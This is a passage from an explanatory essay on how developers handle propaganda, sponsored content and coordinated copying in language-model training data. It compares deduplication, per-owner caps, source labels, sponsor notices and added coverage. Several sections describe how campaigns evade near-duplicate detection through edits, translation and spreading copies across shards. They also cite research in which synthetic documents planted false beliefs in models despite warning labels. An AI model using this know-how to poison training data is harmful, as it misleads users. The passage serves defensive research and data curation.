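| More of the critical sites hide their sponsors, and the matching missed it | Have outsiders investigate a random sample from each side equally thoroughly |
| The filter penalises something harmless that is more common among residents, such as cheap hosting | Remove that clue and see whether the gap shrinks |

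The second cause could explain the whole gap. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the pages with hidden sponsors and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. If about 6.3% of one side's pages and 1.3% of the other's have hidden sponsors, the filter will remove 6% of the first side's pages and 2% of the second's. If this is the cause, the developer should keep the filter as it is. If the third cause is responsible, the developer should fix the filter, even though nobody intended to favour either side.

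Equal removal rates can be misleading too. In the example with twenty hidden campaigns, the developer knew about two on the supporters' side and eight on the other, and removed all ten. If it matched sites using only the hidden sponsors it had found, both sides would have a removal rate of 100% in the test, and the supporters' eight other campaigns would look like honest sites. To catch this bias, someone outside the company has to choose sites at random from both sides and investigate them all equally thoroughly, including those the developer never suspected.

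## What can a developer do besides leaving pages out?

A developer can limit how often a text repeats, cap how much any one owner contributes, label pages with their source, add reliable material on neglected subjects, and tell users who sponsored a page. Removing copies and telling users about sponsors do the least harm to honest publishers. Labels in the training data are less certain to help. None of the main experiments tested them on sponsored or political persuasion, and one suggests that a model can absorb a false claim even when the claim is labeled false.

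### Removing near-duplicates

Developers usually find near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that compares short runs of words instead of whole pages. *FineWeb2* uses it as follows:

1. Software lists every run of five consecutive words on a page.
2. A hash function, a formula that turns text into a seemingly random number, converts each run into a number. The software keeps only the smallest.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each page 112 numbers.
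4. It splits these into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as near-duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group.
5. It keeps one page from each cluster of near-duplicates and records how many there were.

The chance that two pages share any one of these numbers equals their overlap, s, which is the number of runs found on both pages divided by the number found on either. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

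1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Suppose someone copies a long page and changes a few evenly spaced words. Each changed word spoils five runs, so the overlap falls quickly.

| Words changed | Overlap | Chance of catching the copy |
|---|---|---|
| One in 50 | 0.82 | 96% |
| One in 20 | 0.60 | 21% |
| One in 10 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

An AI rewrite usually changes far more than one word in ten. A translation shares almost no runs of words with the original, and FineWeb2 compares only pages in the same language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes that simple text matching can also miss translated copies of test questions.

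Software can compare meanings instead, but this is slower and carries a different risk. *Leveraging LLMs to Create Content Corpora for Niche Domains* (2025) tested MinHash on a collection that initially held 11,792 short ideas taken from websites. About 97% of the items it removed were duplicates, but it found only 69% of the duplicates. Having a language model check possible matches improved another method's detection rate by 17%. On a disputed subject, two residents who each tested a different well might write pages with the same meaning, and merging those pages would discard independent evidence.

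Rewritten copies also teach a model nearly as much as exact ones. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a finding by Shilov and colleagues that near-duplicates add to memorisation at 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. Variety may even make a false claim more influential. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim. Making the documents more varied had little effect on how the models answered direct questions about the claim, but it made them much more likely to rely on the claim in other tasks.

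Removing near-duplicates from a large corpus also has a practical limit. *Olmo 3* looks for exact copies across the whole corpus, but it then splits the remaining 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and looks for near-duplicates only within each part. If fifty lightly edited copies were spread over the parts at random, about 25 would remain after this step.

Some developers then restore part of the weight that copied pages lost, because people often copy useful pages. FineWeb2 describes an earlier scheme in which a page with 5 to 100 duplicates appears five times in training and one with more than 1,000 appears ten times, so a campaign that posted fifty copies of a page would gain from it. FineWeb2's own scheme gives extra weight to pages from clusters of duplicates whose size does best in its quality filters, so the most heavily copied pages usually get no extra weight. *Fine PT-PT Web*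 (2026), a Portuguese corpus, gives a page more weight the more copies it has, but caps the weight for very large clusters, which often contain spam.

Duplicate removal is still a good first step because its mistakes do little harm. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers accept some false positives in exchange for speed. A publisher whose article matches another usually loses only a copy, so the method is useful even though it can't tell a campaign from a news agency.

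### Capping an owner's share

A developer can cap how much of the corpus comes from one owner. The developer adds up each owner's text and, if the total exceeds the cap, samples that owner's pages less often. The same cap can apply to every owner, so nobody has to decide who is manipulative.

A cap on how much each website can contribute would rarely matter in a large English corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the largest domain in C4, a widely used web corpus, supplied less than 0.05% of it. *Organize the Web* (2025) counted, in a sample of Common Crawl, about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. A network of 200 small sites could stay under any reasonable per-site limit.

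The developer therefore has to group sites by owner, which relies on the same clues as a test for coordination and is prone to the same mistakes. Web addresses are a poor guide to ownership. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic pages, points out that one institution may use several hostnames. A blogging service may also host thousands of unrelated writers on one domain. Graf and colleagues showed that text can enter a corpus through public discussion areas on other people's sites, where a cap would count it towards the wrong owner.

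Caps would have a large effect in smaller languages, though not always a good one. Two news sites supply 17.0% and 15.7% of the documents in an Armenian corpus described in *From Zero to Hero* (2026). Capping every site at 5% would remove at least a quarter of that corpus, around 1.1 million documents, with no evidence that either site had done anything wrong. A developer might set a higher limit for such languages, or apply the cap only to political subjects.

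A cap on a network's share of the whole corpus can also miss a campaign that dominates one small subject. Suppose a network wrote 30 of the 40 pages about a village. If the developer limits the network to a quarter of the text on that village, its 30 pages will count for about as much as 3.3 ordinary pages. But if the network wrote all 40, it will supply all the text the model reads about the village, however low the developer sets the weight.

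### Labelling pages in the training data

A developer can keep a page and put a label in front of it, so that the model learns the text together with its source. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested an early version of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored sentences or lines for problems such as toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker.

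Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method called MeCo in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. It puts the site's domain name before each page for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of one trained normally on 240 billion.

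The labels also changed how the model answered. It got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when the researchers put the address of a trivia site before them, compared with 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Replacing addresses with meaningless codes showed that the labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. A developer could therefore give all of a network's sites the same owner label, since their separate addresses wouldn't group them.

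Later studies disagree about which labels are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses let a model reach the usual results with 40% less training text, while labels for quality and topic gave no speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores could also help, but coarse ones didn't. In an experiment with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at working out the context of a short, unlabelled prompt.

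Labelling training texts is practical at scale. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash, a large open model, put the content type, language, domain and source before each one, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

The closest test on news used labels for place. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on news articles with or without the address, country and continent. It then gave both versions a country and asked questions whose answers depend on it, such as which agency publishes the census, to check whether the answer changed when the country did. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, switched correctly in 24.1% of cases when trained with labels and 21.4% when trained without them. Labels didn't make up for missing coverage, since leaving out a continent's news hurt the model's predictions with or without them.

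A developer can go further and train the model to cite the documents it learned from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives each training document an identifier, then trains the model to answer with the identifier of a document that supports its answer. If this worked reliably on a full web corpus, a chatbot could cite the mining company as the source of its claim about the wells.

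### Will a model believe a page that carries a warning?

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found some evidence that a model can learn which sources to trust. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about which alias belonged to whom. One tag marked statements that always agreed with the other training examples, and a second tag marked statements that never did. When the model then trained on new statements, it absorbed more of those with the reliable tag, although nothing else distinguished them. The difference was small but grew with model size.

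*Believe It or Not* is less encouraging. In one test, the researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The models recognised the documents as false when asked directly, yet still learned the claims. Replacing well-known people and institutions in the documents with invented ones made no difference.

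Most campaigns make plausible claims, so this is a serious problem for labels. The two results may be compatible, because the first model could learn how reliable each tag's documents were, while the second model's labels only marked documents as false. A model trained on thousands of pages labelled "distributed for a government" might learn how well such pages match other evidence. The false-document experiment was also an extreme case, because it trained an already pretrained model on a large set of documents that all promoted a single claim.

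Some evidence suggests that labeling false text can limit the damage it does. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model trained on labeled false documents stayed better at telling real things from invented ones than models trained on unlabeled false documents.

A funding label also conveys less than a warning, since a sponsored page may be entirely accurate. To test such labels, a developer could train two small models on the same pages about several disputes, label the sponsors for only one model, and compare how confidently each model repeats the sponsors' claims. Until someone runs this test, a developer shouldn't rely on a label to offset a campaign. MeCo's final stage needs particular care because it omits labels, so any sponsored page included there would reach the model without one.

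### Adding reliable coverage

When a campaign has written nearly everything on a subject, the best remedy is to find other sources to add to the training data. Developers already do this for technical subjects. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that finance, law and science were among the least represented subjects in Common Crawl, and recommended adding company filings, court records and academic papers.

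For news, a developer could license the archives of independent outlets that have blocked crawlers, or pay local journalists to publish in languages where state media dominate. Licensing would address the recent loss of independent outlets' pages from English crawls.

Adding the other side's propaganda is a poor substitute for independent reporting. Li and colleagues asked four older models about 251 disputed territories in several languages while letting them retrieve state media. The models saw articles either from only the country whose language the question was in or from all the countries claiming the territory. The mixed articles made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but those answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their measure of accuracy.

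Choosing what to add raises some of the same problems as choosing what to remove. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that models need carefully selected material to check political claims reliably, even when they can search the web. It also found that two GPT models tended to cite sources that were left-leaning and highly rated for credibility. A developer that pays for coverage of data centres would have a conflict of interest, so someone else should choose the journalists. There may also be nothing reliable to add about a village that no reporter can reach.

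### Naming the sponsor when a chatbot retrieves a page

A chatbot answer that uses a Clock Tower X page could include a note that an American firm distributes the page on behalf of Israel. The developer's software could look up each site in a list built from public registers and show the sponsor beside the link. The user would then see the sponsor even if the model left it out of the answer, as Perplexity and Copilot did in Drop Site's test.

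The software could also pass the sponsor's name to the model, but the effect is hard to predict. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached. Several models strongly preferred certain outlets, and telling them to ignore the source mostly didn't work. Preferences also depended on how an outlet was named. One small OpenAI model preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle.

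A site could mislead a model by giving itself a name that resembles a respected institution's. The developer should therefore take the sponsor's name from its own records instead of the page, and check how different wordings change the model's answers. Even a model that judges a source correctly may not use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that treats this and misjudging the source as separate failures.

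A wrong sponsor label does less damage than wrongly removing a page, and the developer can correct the label the same day. Labels don't help when nobody has identified the sponsor, or when the model repeats a claim it learned in pretraining without linking to a source.

### Does a model need to have seen propaganda?

A model that has never read propaganda might be worse at recognising it. None of the studies on data filtering tested this directly, but several tested toxic text, such as insults and hate speech. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic pages out of pretraining made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. The loss can be small, as when a filter that removed 0.9% of one corpus lowered the identification score by 0.5 points.

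*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed different amounts of 4chan text into a clean corpus. Models trained on more of it were more toxic at first but, up to a point, were also easier to steer away from toxicity later. The researchers attribute this to the models having formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity.

Filtering works better against specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text about biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of a model, and contrasted this with weaker results for toxicity. Propaganda probably resembles both in part. A false report that an army has taken a village is a specific claim that a model can do without. The habit of blaming every problem on foreigners is more like a style, and a model may need to know that style to recognise it.

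Developers can also train a model to recognize propaganda after pretraining. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that a small language model trained on a few hundred labelled articles identified propaganda in a similar test set with 98% precision and recall. The model had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, so the result doesn't show that a model with no earlier exposure to propaganda could do the same. Still, it gives developers a reason to archive the pages they remove, record why they removed them, and use them to train and test detectors.

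### Six cases

The table applies these tests and remedies to six kinds of source. "Disputed" marks a remedy that reasonable people might reject even if they agreed on the facts.

| Source | Conduct tests | Content tests | Cost of a mistake | Proportionate remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied network with hidden owners | Fails for hidden ownership and coordination | Mixed, since many claims may be true or unchecked | Low if others report the same facts, higher on obscure subjects | Keep one copy and cap the sites as one owner. Remove them if the evidence is strong |
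| Disclosed government-funded institute | Mostly passes, though its name may mislead | Often accurate but selective | Removal punishes disclosure, while unmarked use makes it look independent | Keep it and name the sponsor at retrieval. Disputed |
| Anonymous dissident blog | Passes, unless the test penalises missing names | Often impossible to check, and may be on a government's ban list | Very high if it is the only independent source | Keep it at full weight and tell users that the author is unidentified. Disputed |
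| Union's template letters | Passes, because the coordination is open | Mostly opinion, with a few claims to check | Low for the copies, higher for the last one | Keep one letter and record how many people sent it. Disputed |
| Ghostwritten scientific article | Passes until someone exposes the real author, then fails | May pass, since the findings could be correct | Removal can lose sound data, while keeping it can make a company look like independent experts | Keep it with a note on authorship, and add independent studies. Disputed |
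| Openly state-run broadcaster | Passes, unless it hides its owner elsewhere | Varies widely between broadcasters | High in languages with few other sources | Name the state, cap its share and add independent reporting. Disputed |

The easiest case is a network of sites that publish the same text. A developer can reasonably keep one copy and remove the rest without being sure who runs the sites, but needs much better evidence to remove the last copy. Even with that evidence, the developer might keep it if the network is the only source on a subject, and look for other reporting before the next training run.

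The Hanover Institute belongs in the second row. Someone who thinks an institute's name and appearance matter more than its footer could reasonably want to reduce Hanover's weight as well, especially if it publishes dozens of reports in a day. The cap on owners would limit that volume without treating open sponsorship as a fault.

People may disagree about how a chatbot should handle the dissident blog's serious accusations against named individuals. A chatbot that repeats an anonymous claim of torture may expose a real crime or defame an innocent guard. One developer might let the model learn from the blog but have the chatbot look for a second source before naming anyone, while another might worry that no second source will ever exist. Neither developer should ask the blogger to reveal their own name.

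Recording how many people sent the union's letter helps to avoid two mistakes. A model trained on only one copy may underestimate how many members care about their pensions, and a model trained on every copy may overrate the letter's claims about the pension fund. A critic could object that counting senders still rewards groups that are good at organising, and that a company could invent the senders.

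Some scientists would remove the ghostwritten article entirely after a retraction, because false authorship makes it hard to trust anything else in the paper. Others would keep the data and remove the conclusions. Adding a note to the training data may not do much, because the warnings in *Believe It or Not* had little effect, so removal is easier to defend here than for a page whose only fault is not naming its sponsor. When the chatbot retrieves the article, it can show the retraction and the company's role.

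People probably disagree most about the state-run broadcaster. Bergmanis and colleagues blocked Russian state media. Someone else might keep it, clearly labelled, because users sometimes need to know what the Russian government is saying. Both could accept different rules for independent public broadcasters, such as those behind the state media pages in Scottish Gaelic, since they can contradict the governments that fund them. The developer would have to review such decisions regularly. Voice of America has been reclassified, for example, so a label that was right for its older articles may be wrong for its newer ones.
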